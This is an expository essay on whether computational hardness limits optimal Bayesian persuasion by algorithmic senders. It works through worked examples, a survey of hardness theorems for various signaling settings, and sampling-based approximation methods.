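# Does computational hardness limit what powerful algorithmic senders can achieve by persuasion?

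## What is the sender computing, and why might hardness protect receivers?

Information design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how a party who knows more than others can influence what they do by choosing what to tell them. The better-informed party, called the sender, might be a prosecutor, a drug company, a platform that ranks products or an AI system that answers questions. The receiver hears the sender's message, updates its beliefs and then acts. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) distinguishes this kind of influence from influence that works through incentives, such as payments and threats, or by making an action easier to carry out. The sender in these models can only supply information, and receivers understand how that information was produced.

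Finding the best way to persuade people is an optimization problem, and computer scientists have proven several versions of it intractable. This might limit how far powerful platforms and AI systems can steer people. Whether it does depends on what the sender computes and what happens to receivers when the computation fails.

### Persuading a receiver who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model. A sender and a receiver both care about some fact about the world, called the state, which only the sender will observe. They share a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Before observing the state, the sender commits to a signaling scheme, a possibly randomized rule that determines which message to send in each state. The receiver knows the rule. After receiving a message, the receiver uses Bayes's rule to update the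 prior to a revised belief, called the posterior, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must by law report the full result. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, since innocence is more likely than guilt. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The test then returns "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants with that result are guilty. This leaves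 the judge indifferent between the two verdicts, and she convicts because the model breaks ties in the sender's favor. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to maximize convictions.

Bayes's rule restricts the sender only by requiring that the receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior. Here the judge assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 six times in ten and 0 four times in ten, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. With two possible states, the sender can plot its payoff against the receiver's belief and read the optimum off the graph. Such a graph can't be drawn for more than three states, because it would need more than three dimensions.

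Commitment is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where something binds the sender, such as disclosure law for prosecutors, public registration of clinical trials or a school's fixed grading policy. They also prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as it would in any other communication game. The sender's optimum, the highest expected payoff any scheme can give it, is therefore an upper bound on what it can achieve through any form of communication with a Bayesian receiver.

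A sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages lead to the same action, the sender can merge them and that action stays best, so every scheme boils down to a set of recommendations. A scheme is persuasive if following each recommendation is the receiver's best choice, given what the recommendation reveals. Two computer scientists, Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the sender's problem as a linear program. Let λ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, let φ(θ, i) be the probability that the scheme recommends action i in that state, and let s and r be the payoffs of sender and receiver. The sender looks for the φ that solves

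$$\max_{\varphi} \sum_{\theta}\sum_{i} \lambda(\theta)\,\varphi(\theta,i)\,s_i(\theta)$$

subject to the persuasiveness constraints

$$\sum_{\theta} \lambda(\theta)\,\varphi(\theta,i)\,\big[r_i(\theta)-r_j(\theta)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all actions } i, j,$$

with the probabilities φ(θ, i) adding up to 1 in every state. That table of probabilities is what the sender computes. For the prosecutor it has four entries, one for each pairing of guilt or innocence with a verdict.

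### Two stocks and an adviser

In Dughmi and Xu's own example, the sender also cares about the state. An investor must buy one of two stocks. Each stock's type is independently low, moderate or high with equal probability. The investor wants short-term returns, which are 0 for a low stock, 1 + δ for a moderate one and 2 for a high one, where δ is small and positive. The sender is an adviser who sees the types and wants good long-term performance, so the adviser's payoff is 1 if the investor buys a moderate stock and 0 otherwise.

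If the adviser says nothing, either stock is worth (0 + 1 + δ + 2)/3 = 1 + δ/3 to the investor, who picks one and gets a moderate stock a third of the time. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one, which happens with probability 5/9. With probability 3/9 the best available stock is moderate, and with probability 1/9 both are low. The investor then expects 2 × 5/9 + (1 + δ) × 3/9 = 13/9 + δ/3. The adviser expects 1/3 in both cases.

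The adviser's optimal scheme recommends the moderate stock when exactly one stock is moderate, and otherwise picks a stock by coin flip. An investor who follows the advice gets a moderate stock whenever there is one, which is 5/9 of the time, and no scheme can do better. In the other 4/9 of cases, the recommended stock is equally likely to be low or high, so it is worth 1 on average. Overall, the recommended stock is worth 1 + 5δ/9 on average and the other stock is worth 1 + δ/9, so the investor does best to follow the advice.

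| What the adviser does | Adviser's expected payoff | Investor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 1/3 | 1 + δ/3 |
| Reveals both types | 1/3 | 13/9 + δ/3 |
| Uses the optimal scheme | 5/9 | 1 + 5δ/9 |

The optimal scheme works by hiding whether a stock that isn't moderate is high or low, which is what the investor most wants to know.

This case can be solved by hand, but the linear program grows quickly as stocks are added. With n stocks, each with three possible types, there are 3ⁿ states, and the program has one unknown for each pair of state and stock. Twenty stocks give about 3.5 billion states, so writing out the full program is impractical. But a few dozen probabilities and payoffs describe the whole market, and the question is whether an algorithm can work from that short description instead.

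### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how running time grows with the size n of the input. A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, while an exponential-time method takes something like 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Quasi-polynomial time, n to the power log n, falls in between, at about 2 × 10¹³ if the logarithm has base 2. By convention, "fast" or "tractable" means polynomial-time.

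One NP-hard problem, called PARTITION, is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Checking a proposed split takes a few additions, but finding one may mean searching through an enormous number of splits. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers think none exists, but nobody has proven this, so claims of hardness depend on a widely held conjecture. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting solutions, such as the number of equal splits in PARTITION. Counting the splits also settles whether any exist.

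Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's optimum exactly is #P-hard when the receiver's actions (here, the stocks) are independent but have different distributions. They also give a polynomial-time method that works when the distributions are all the same. Small changes in the set-up can thus determine whether the problem is hard.

A worst-case hardness result like this means that no fast method solves every instance, but a fast method may still solve nearly all the instances that come up in practice. Average-case hardness, a much stronger property, means that no fast method solves most instances drawn from some stated distribution. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) uses PARTITION to illustrate the limits of worst-case hardness. The problem is NP-hard in general, but polynomial-time methods solve it when the numbers in the list are small enough.

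A problem that is hard to solve exactly may still be easy to approximate. For PARTITION, fast methods get as close to an equal split as one likes. A signaling scheme can be approximate in two ways. It can fall a little short of the sender's optimum, or it can be only ε-persuasive, meaning that a receiver who follows its recommendations loses at most ε in expected payoff compared with the best alternative. A bi-criteria approximation allows both. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) shows that even a bi-criteria approximation can take at least quasi-polynomial time in public signaling, where many receivers hear the same message, assuming that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time.

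### The protection argument

Written out, the comforting thought has four premises.

1. The sender's problem is hard: no fast method finds the sender's optimum.
2. So even a very capable sender cannot solve the instances it meets.
3. A sender that misses the optimum loses a lot.
4. What the sender loses, receivers gain.

If all four premises hold, receivers are safe from a powerful sender because the sender's optimum is intractable to compute. Complexity theorems bear directly only on premise 1. Premise 2 moves from the worst case to the typical case by requiring hardness on the instances the sender meets. Premise 3 requires approximate answers to be poor. Premise 4 is about how the two sides' payoffs move together, not about computation.

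The argument that computational hardness protects people from manipulation has defenders, but mostly on subjects other than persuasion. The clearest example is *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989). It was already known that every voting rule meeting some mild conditions sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting preferences. Bartholdi and colleagues studied a rule that chess federations use, in the same or nearly the same form, to break ties in tournaments. They proved that finding a dishonest ballot that helps is NP-complete (in NP and NP-hard), even for a voter who knows everyone else's ballot. Complexity, they wrote, "might protect the integrity of social choice".

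That idea started a research program and also drew steady criticism. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe software agents as having the patience and computing power to look for manipulations systematically, which is similar to the worry about algorithmic senders. They also report the main objection to relying on hardness as a barrier, which is that NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. Walsh (2011) devotes a survey, *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, to the same doubt.

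A broader version of the argument is that computational hardness limits AI in general. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs this argument, finds forms of it in the writers Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, and rejects it. Its reasons include that average cases can be easy, that approximations are often good enough, and that two agents facing the same asymptotic limits can still differ enormously in speed. Naam was writing about runaway self-improvement and Myhrvold about the future of human work, not about persuasion. A 2025 blog post by the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, comes closer to persuasion. It argues that naturally occurring hard problems will limit any AI, however clever, and it includes deceiving people in a list of things people fear a superintelligent machine might do. This implies that hardness would protect people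 from deception, but the post never shows that deceiving people is one of the hard problems. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues instead that complexity theory sets no practical bound on AI, because the theory's results mainly concern methods that must handle arbitrary instances.

The closest work on persuasion itself is Wojtowicz (2024), *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, which uses a different model in which the persuader looks for a subset of facts that raises the receiver's belief in some claim above a threshold. Wojtowicz argues that finding such a subset is NP-hard, while adopting it once supplied is easy. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, contends that the original proof is wrong because it would also apply when the threshold is certainty, a case solvable in polynomial time, and offers a new proof that the general problem is NP-hard. Wojtowicz offers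 the hardness result as an explanation of why persuasion has always taken so much skilled human labor and why people remain susceptible to it even when all the relevant information is public, and does not conclude that receivers are safe.

Dughmi and Xu treat their hardness theorem as evidence of how persuasion differs from auction design and do not suggest that it protects receivers. So no one appears to have set out the protection argument in full for signaling itself. The argument combines the hardness theorems with the hope that Bartholdi and colleagues had for elections.

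### Do receivers gain what the sender loses?

Premise 4 can be tested inside the model, with no computational assumptions. A Bayesian receiver who knows the scheme always has the option of ignoring the message and acting on the prior. In symbols, if message σ arrives with probability α(σ) and action i is then worth r(i, σ) to the receiver, then

$$\sum_{\sigma} \alpha(\sigma)\,\max_i r(i,\sigma) \;\ge\; \max_i \sum_{\sigma} \alpha(\sigma)\,r(i,\sigma).$$

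The right-hand side is the receiver's expected payoff without a message, so even an exactly computed optimal scheme leaves the receiver no worse off on average. This guarantee holds only if the receiver knows the scheme and updates correctly, and real people may do neither. It also requires the receiver's payoff to depend only on the state and its own action, because extra information can hurt receivers whose payoffs depend on one another's choices.

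Where the guarantee applies, the option of ignoring the message already protects the receiver from harm, so hardness can only affect how much of the information's value reaches the receiver. The judge is right 70 percent of the time under silence and 100 percent under full disclosure, and the prosecutor's optimum leaves her at 70. The investor would gain 4/9 from full disclosure over silence, but the adviser's optimum passes on only 2δ/9 of that.

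Suppose the sender can't find its optimal scheme. In the stock example, the adviser's expected payoff drops from 5/9 to 1/3 whether it falls back on silence or full disclosure, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other. With δ = 0.09, the investor expects 1.05 under the optimal scheme, about 1.47 under full disclosure, and 1.03 under silence. The same loss to the sender can therefore mean a large gain or a small loss for the receiver.

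The prosecutor, by contrast, prefers full disclosure to silence, because silence gives him no convictions and full disclosure gives him a 30 percent conviction rate. If those were his only options, he would disclose everything and the judge would get every verdict right. Premise 4 is strongest in a case like this, where the sender's easy alternative to the optimum happens to be honesty.

Near the prosecutor's optimum, the effect of a small error depends on its direction. Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom the test flags as guilty. The optimum is x = 3/7. Up to that point, the conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7x and the judge is right with probability 1 − 0.7x. Each percentage point of convictions the prosecutor loses by being too cautious therefore adds a point to the judge's accuracy, as premise 4 requires. If x rises above 3/7, the judge stops believing the test and acquits everyone,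 so the prosecutor gets no convictions. The judge gains nothing, because she is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be with no test.

The judge can even end up worse off than if the sender had stayed silent. Suppose she ignores small differences and still convicts on a "guilty" reading when x is 1/2. The scheme is now only ε-persuasive (with ε about 0.08), the conviction rate rises to 65 percent, and she is right only 65 percent of the time. A sender that settles for approximate persuasiveness can do better than its exact optimum by making receivers who go along worse off, although they never lose more than ε relative to silence.

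A voter who can't work out a profitable lie can submit a true ranking, so computational failure tends to produce honesty. A sender who can't work out the best scheme has no such default, which probably explains why the idea that hardness is protective looked more natural for elections than for signaling.

Premise 4 does hold exactly when the two sides are in pure conflict, with every gain to the receiver an equal loss to the sender. But then any persuasive scheme leaves the receiver at least as well off as silence would, and so leaves the sender no better off. The sender's best policy is to say nothing, which takes no computation, so premise 1 fails.

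The instances in Dughmi and Xu's #P-hardness proof are close to this case. The sender's and receiver's payoffs sum to zero on every action but one, which gives the sender a very small amount c and the receiver nothing. The payoffs never sum to more than c, so premise 4 holds almost exactly. But by the same reasoning as before, no persuasive scheme can give the sender more than c above what it gets by staying silent. A sender that gives up on these hard instances and stays silent therefore loses at most c, so premise 3 fails on the same instances that establish premise 1.

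## Which signaling problems have been proven hard, and in what sense?

Other hardness proofs use instances where the sender has far more at stake than in Dughmi and Xu's, and several also rule out fast approximations. How strongly a theorem supports the protection argument depends on the task it proves hard, the inputs it covers and the conjecture it relies on.

### One receiver: hard to evaluate, perhaps easy to carry out

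Dughmi and Xu proved that computing the sender's optimal expected payoff is #P-hard when the types of the receiver's actions are drawn independently from different distributions. The input is a short list of each action's possible types, with their probabilities and payoffs.

The proof starts from the problem of computing the Khintchine constant of a list of numbers. This is the average absolute value of the total when a fair coin flip decides whether to add or subtract each number. For the list 1, 2, 3, the absolute value is 6, 4, 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the constant is 3. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs, and earlier researchers had proven that computing the constant is #P-hard.

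To connect this to persuasion, Dughmi and Xu summarize a scheme by a table that gives, for every message, action and type, the probability that the message is sent and the action has that type. The table is small and determines both sides' expected payoffs, but many tables don't match any actual scheme, and it can be hard to find out whether a given one does. Dughmi and Xu take a candidate table with two equally likely messages and build one of their nearly zero-sum persuasion problems around it, in which a single action pays the sender a tiny amount c. They choose the payoffs so that the sender's optimum reaches (c − 1)/2 if and only if the table matches a real scheme. A fast method for computing the optimum would therefore give a fast way to test whether a table matches a scheme, and a standard result in optimization turns such a test into a fast method for computing Khintchine constants.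 The sender gets −1/2 in these problems by revealing nothing, so the hard question is whether sending messages can increase that payoff by c/2.

This result shows that computing the sender's expected payoff is #P-hard. But to steer someone, a sender only needs a recommendation for the one state it has observed, which can be much easier to compute. For example, the Khintchine constant is the value of a simple two-message scheme that sends "plus" if the signed total is positive and "minus" if it is negative. Choosing the right message takes about n additions, while computing the scheme's average result is #P-hard.

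Dughmi and Xu note that their theorem rules out a fast method for producing a description of the optimal scheme from which one can calculate its payoff. It doesn't rule out a fast method that takes each state as it comes and draws a recommendation with the right probabilities. They compare this to Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction, in which a seller can pick the winner from the bids without calculating the expected revenue.

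A fast method of this kind wouldn't contradict the theorem. One could estimate the expected payoff by running it many times, but the error would shrink only with the square root of the number of runs. Since c can be exponentially small, detecting a gain of c/2 could take exponentially many runs.

Dughmi and Xu left open whether such a method exists, and no one appears to have settled the question since. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) restates the #P-hardness and gives a polynomial-time method for independent actions when the sender has a limited number of messages. That method guarantees only a constant fraction of the optimum, so the exact problem stays open. For a single receiver, the theorem supports premise 1 only in a narrow sense, because calculating the optimal scheme's value is hard but using the scheme might still be easy.

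Dughmi and Xu also prove a limit for a sender who knows the prior only through samples. Even with two actions and two states, no method that uses a bounded number of samples can be exactly persuasive and also come within a fixed distance of the optimum, because two priors can be almost impossible to tell apart and still require different schemes. This limit comes from the sender's incomplete information about the prior, so a faster computer wouldn't help, although more data might.

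### One public message for two opponents

Hardness results are stronger when several people receive the same message. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2018) studies a two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs depend on the state. The sender sees the state, sends both players one public message and wants the first player to do as well as possible. Each player's payoff depends on what the other does, unlike the judge's or the investor's. Once the players share a given belief, a fast algorithm finds their best strategies, so any hardness comes from choosing what to reveal.

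One of Dughmi's games is played on a network, and the state is a node drawn at random. An attacker scores 1 by picking a node linked to the state node. A defender also picks a node, and the attacker pays a penalty if the defender picks the state node or the attacker's node. The sender sides with the attacker. Naming the state node would tell the defender which node to pick, so a better message reveals only that the state is in a certain group of nodes. The group should be large, so that the defender can't guess well, and have many internal links, so that the attacker's pick usually succeeds. The best scheme splits the network into groups like this.

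Finding such groups seems hard even in random networks. Suppose someone links each pair of n nodes with probability 1/2, then picks k nodes and links all of them to one another, forming a clique. The planted clique problem is to find this hidden group. Despite much effort, nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works when k is much smaller than √n, and the planted clique conjecture is that none exists. Dughmi hides enough cliques to cover most of the network. He proves that recovering a constant fraction of them is no easier than recovering a single planted clique, and that anyone with a near-optimal scheme could recover that fraction. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method finds the optimal scheme.

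If the sender accepts a small error, it matters whether that error is fixed, such as 1 percent, or shrinks as the game grows. Dughmi's construction needs payoffs that grow with the size of the game, so when they are rescaled to a fixed range, the error that his proof rules out shrinks toward zero. He rules out a fixed error only for games in which one player has too many strategies to list.

Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2016) improved on both results in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*. They proved that it is NP-hard to reach any desired error ε in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. This result relies on P ≠ NP, the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast method, instead of the less widely accepted planted clique conjecture. They also proved, under the planted clique conjecture, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee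 a certain fixed error, even when the input lists every strategy.

Nobody expects a proof that reaching a fixed error is NP-hard, because a quasi-polynomial method for it already exists, and every problem in NP would then have one too. The most one can hope to prove is that quasi-polynomial time is necessary. In *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, Rubinstein (2019) proves this under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of short conditions, takes exponential time. Rubinstein considers it more believable than the planted clique conjecture because it concerns the worst case, while the planted clique conjecture requires random instances to be hard.

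Rubinstein's proof turns a logic puzzle with n variables into a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Each picks about √n variables and proposes values for them. As in the birthday paradox, two groups of this size have a fair chance of sharing a condition that the game can check. Both players mainly want their values to fit a fragment that is part of the state, and Alice gets a small bonus if her values also fit Bob's. The sender, who wants Alice to do well, can secure that bonus by announcing a solution to the whole puzzle, if there is one.

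The bound follows from the size of the game. A group of √n variables has roughly 2 to the power √n possible assignments, so the game has about N = 2^√n strategies. If the puzzle takes about 2ⁿ steps, then in terms of the game that is

$$2^{n} = \left(2^{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{\sqrt{n}} = N^{\log_2 N},$$

which is quasi-polynomial. (The exact bound is slightly weaker, by logarithmic factors in the exponent.)

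This proof rules out only approximations within a small constant error. Alice can expect a payoff of δ − δ² + δ³ if the puzzle is solvable, where δ is a small constant, and loses some fraction of the δ³ term if it isn't. Even at δ = 0.1, that term is 0.001, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. The proof therefore doesn't rule out algorithms that lose the sender a few percent.

Rubinstein also proves that getting within some fixed percentage of the optimum is NP-hard for a game where Alice's payoffs can be negative. Percentages mean less there, because even a small error is a large percentage of an optimum close to zero. He argues that his result doesn't depend on this effect, but leaves the case of nonnegative payoffs open.

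Premise 4 is weak in these games because Alice and Bob are both receivers, and when the sender misses its optimum, Alice loses exactly what Bob gains.

### Voters whom the sender may slightly mislead

All these proofs about public messages depend on receivers who affect one another. Castiglioni and colleagues instead study voters who choose between two candidates and care only about the state and their own vote. The sender wants its candidate to get at least k votes.

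They give an example with three voters and three equally likely states, A, B and C. Voter 1 likes the sender's candidate only in state A, voter 2 only in B and voter 3 only in C. Voting for the candidate is worth 1 to a voter in the state where they like the candidate and −1 in the other two, while voting for the rival is always worth −1/4. With no information, voting for the candidate is worth −1/3 on average to each voter, so all three vote for the rival. With full disclosure, the candidate gets one vote. The candidate always gets two votes if the sender instead announces one of the two states that did not occur, chosen by coin flip. After "not A", for example, voters 2 and 3 each think there is an even chance that their state has occurred, so voting for the candidate is worth 0 to them on average, which is better than −1/4.

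The sender's scheme leaves the voters better off than silence but worse off than full disclosure. Each voter's expected utility is −1/12 under the scheme, −1/4 under silence and 1/6 under full disclosure. Like the adviser, a sender who couldn't find the scheme would have no reason to prefer disclosure to silence, since neither would win the sender a majority.

With many voters and states, the sender has to find a belief that wins over k voters at once. Each voter has one inequality, which holds if the belief makes the candidate at least as good for that voter as the rival. There may be an enormous number of ways to choose which k inequalities to satisfy.

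Castiglioni and colleagues encode a logic puzzle in the inequalities. Most of the voters constrain the sender, because the candidate needs all of their votes and they support the candidate only if the belief has a certain form. The remaining voters support the candidate only if the belief matches consistent answers to the puzzle. If the puzzle has a solution, some scheme wins the election with certainty. If it has none, no message can get k votes, even if voters accept a loss of up to ε.

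Because of that gap between always and never, any scheme that guaranteed even a small fraction of the optimum would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, finding such a scheme therefore takes at least quasi-polynomial time for any approximation factor, even if the scheme only has to be ε-persuasive. Castiglioni and colleagues also cite a 2017 theorem for exactly persuasive public schemes, which rules out close approximation in polynomial time unless P = NP, even with two actions per receiver and a linear objective for the sender. The voting theorem is stronger in that it also covers ε-persuasive schemes.

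"Slightly" is a real restriction, though. In the proof, ε is smaller than 1/12,000, with voters' payoffs between 0 and 1. Real voters probably don't notice differences that small, and the proof doesn't cover a sender who can exploit larger mistakes. Within its limits, the theorem supports premise 3 much better than Dughmi and Xu's does, because in some elections that the sender could win for certain, a polynomial-time method gets the sender nothing.

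### Lying about the scheme

In every model so far, receivers know how the sender produces its messages. Rubinstein also considers a sender who lies about this. In his example, a mechanic promises a buyer to report any problem found in an hour's inspection of a used car. But the mechanic favors the seller and always reports that the car is in excellent condition. The buyer interprets the report as if the mechanic had kept the promise.

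The sender chooses two schemes, announces one and uses the other. Alice and Bob, again opponents in a zero-sum game, update their beliefs according to the announced scheme, while the messages come from the scheme actually used. That scheme may only send messages that the announced scheme could also have sent. The sender wants the pair of schemes that gives Alice the highest expected payoff.

The mechanic's best lie takes no computation, but Rubinstein proves that in general, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find a lie whose value is within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best one. Every lie is within 1 of the best, so this leaves almost no room for a guarantee.

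The proof combines two games. With probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, the state selects a trivial game in which Alice gets 1 if Bob picks any of his first n actions and 0 if he picks his last one. Otherwise it selects a hard game, in which Bob's last action gives him a safe payoff and his first n actions are better for him only if he gets a sufficiently helpful message. Such a message exists only if a logic puzzle has a solution. If the puzzle has a solution, Alice announces that she will send helpful messages in the hard game and a special symbol in the trivial one, but she actually sends a helpful message every time. Bob thinks he is in the hard game, avoids his last action and almost always loses. If the puzzle has no solution, no announcement can persuade Bob to give up his last action, and Alice gets almost nothing.

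This theorem fits the protection argument better than any other. Bob is wrong about the scheme, so the guarantee that a receiver does no worse than under silence no longer applies, and he can lose from persuasion. If Alice can't find the helpful message, she gets almost nothing and Bob avoids the loss. Premises 1, 3 and 4 hold on these instances. Only premise 2 is missing, because the hardness is still worst-case.

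But Bob has to be extremely trusting, because the announced scheme sends a helpful message with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about one in a billion for n = 30, and he sees one every time. Rubinstein lists as a weakness of the model that players must believe a dishonest sender, and he expects that they would eventually stop believing the messages if the game went on forever. The mechanic's lying is more realistic, but his problem is computationally easy.

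### Hidden preferences, overlapping channels and traffic

A sender often doesn't know what the receiver wants. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) proves that if the receiver's payoffs depend on a random type, guaranteeing a constant fraction of the optimum is NP-hard even with two actions. In a related setting where the receiver has private information, *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives an exponential-time algorithm. The paper describes the running time as a limitation of its algorithm and notes that an earlier hardness proof needs many actions, so that proof doesn't cover a receiver with two.

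*Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) considers a receiver who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Its hardness result depends on a compact description of the receiver's attitude to risk, and the paper does not claim hardness for a standard risk measure when the input is an explicit table. Dughmi and Xu's theorem also depends on a compact input, because the linear program can be solved quickly when the input lists every state.

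Messages can also reach people through overlapping channels. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who reports to managers whose supervisors see everything they see. Suppose each extra buyer is worth more to the supplier the more buyers there already are. If messages are fully private, a fast method finds the optimum. Zabarnyi proves that the problem becomes NP-hard when managers sit in chains of just three, and that, unless P = NP, no method can guarantee an error of at most ε for every ε > 0 in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε.

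Bhaskar and colleagues study a sender who wants to minimize average travel time for drivers who slow one another down. Even when delays grow linearly with traffic, it is NP-hard to guarantee an average below 4/3 of the best achievable. Full disclosure already guarantees 4/3, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee better. Because this sender wants what is good for drivers on average, hardness lengthens their trips instead of protecting them.

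| Setting | What is hard | Assumption | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One receiver (Dughmi and Xu) | Computing the exact optimal expected payoff; carrying out the scheme state by state remains open | P ≠ NP (the task is #P-hard) | Independent actions with different, explicitly listed distributions |
| One receiver, prior known through samples (Dughmi and Xu) | Being exactly persuasive and within a fixed distance of the optimum | None, since the limit is on information | Two actions and two states suffice |
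| Public message, zero-sum game (Dughmi) | Finding the optimal scheme | Planted clique conjecture | Games with all strategies listed |
| Public message, zero-sum game (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Any error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε; also some fixed error in polynomial time | P ≠ NP for the former, planted clique conjecture for the latter | Games with all strategies listed |
| Public message, zero-sum game (Rubinstein) | Some fixed error in less than quasi-polynomial time; also some fixed percentage in polynomial time | Exponential Time Hypothesis for the former, P ≠ NP for the latter | Payoffs from −1 to 1 for the fixed error; positive and negative payoffs for the percentage |
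| Public message, voting (Castiglioni and colleagues) | Any approximation, even if only ε-persuasive, in less than quasi-polynomial time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Two candidates, many voters and states, very small ε |
| Lying about the scheme (Rubinstein) | Coming within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best lie | P ≠ NP | Zero-sum games with payoffs from 0 to 1 and players who believe the announcement |
| Hidden receiver type (*Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*) | Guaranteeing a constant fraction of the optimum | P ≠ NP | Two actions, random type |
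| Overlapping channels (Zabarnyi) | Any error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε | P ≠ NP | Two states, chains of three receivers, purchases that reinforce one another |
| Traffic (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Guaranteeing an average travel time below 4/3 of the best | P ≠ NP | Road networks with linear delays |

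## How much does a sender lose by settling for an approximate answer?

Contrary to premise 3, a sender facing a single receiver need not lose much by missing its optimum. Dughmi and Xu give a method that finds an ε-persuasive scheme within any chosen error ε of the sender's optimum, in time polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε. The method needs only a way to draw states from the prior, not a written description of it. It therefore works for independent actions with different distributions, where the sender can draw a state by drawing a type for each action, even though computing the optimal payoff in that case is #P-hard.

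### Solving the problem on a sample

The sender never writes out a full scheme. Each time it observes a state, it works out a recommendation for that state in four steps:

1. It draws K − 1 other states from the prior.
2. It inserts the true state into this list at a random position.
3. It solves the linear program as if the K listed states were equally likely and the only ones possible, and lets each recommendation cost the receiver up to ε.
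4. It sends the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state, randomizing if the solution does.

Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty but can look up the facts of past cases. He draws nine of them and adds the present one. If three of the ten defendants are guilty, the best scheme for these ten cases (with ε set to zero) recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for each innocent one with probability 3/7. The prosecutor applies this scheme to the present defendant. For the next defendant he draws nine new cases, which may include more or fewer guilty people.

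The judge never sees the sample, but she still loses at most ε on average by following the recommendation. The true state was drawn from the prior, like the other K − 1 states in the sample, and its position is random. Someone who saw the sample but not that position would consider every entry equally likely to be the true one. The sender solved the linear program for exactly that belief, so this person would lose at most ε by following the recommendation. This bound holds for every sample, so it also holds on average over samples, which is what matters to the judge because she sees only the recommendation.

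The prosecutor must put the present case at a random position in the list because a linear program can have many optimal solutions. The solver might return one that convicts the first three of the seven innocent defendants on the list and acquits the other four. If the prosecutor always put the present case first, he would recommend conviction for almost every innocent defendant, and a judge who knew this would ignore his recommendations.

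The sender's expected payoff equals the average value of the linear program over samples, so this average must be close to the true optimum for the sender to lose little. To prove that it is, Dughmi and Xu take the sender's optimal scheme for the real prior and check how it performs on a sample. If the scheme sends a recommendation often, many sampled states contribute to the receiver's average loss from following it, so the average on the sample is close to the real one. If the scheme sends a recommendation rarely, the sample average may depend on only a few states, and bad luck could make following the recommendation look very harmful.

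Dughmi and Xu therefore alter the scheme by replacing any recommendation whose total probability is below ε/(4n), where n is the number of actions, with the action that is best for the receiver in that state. These honest recommendations are persuasive on any sample. The replacement happens with probability at most ε/4, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so it lowers the sender's expected payoff by at most ε/2. Errors in the sample averages and the small chance of a very unrepresentative sample each add at most ε/4 to the loss. The linear program does at least as well as this altered scheme whenever the sample is good, so the sender loses at most ε on average.

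This argument also explains how many samples the guarantee requires. The recommendations that remain can be as rare as ε/4n, so measuring their cost to within ε means measuring averages over the whole sample to within ε × ε/4n. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of that accuracy:

$$K = \frac{256\,n^2}{\varepsilon^4}\,\ln\frac{4n}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Actions | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
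|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45,000 | 45 million | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 1.8 million | 1.5 billion | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 270 million | 2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

An error of 0.5 is a quarter of the payoff range, so the guarantees in the first column are weak. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the linear program has about 15 billion unknowns, and the sender has to solve a new one for every message. This takes polynomial time but isn't practical. For twenty stocks with three types each, the guarantee at ε = 0.1 requires about 7 billion samples, which is twice the number of states. Sampling helps only in larger markets. A hundred such stocks have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ states, and the guarantee still requires 2 × 10¹¹ samples.

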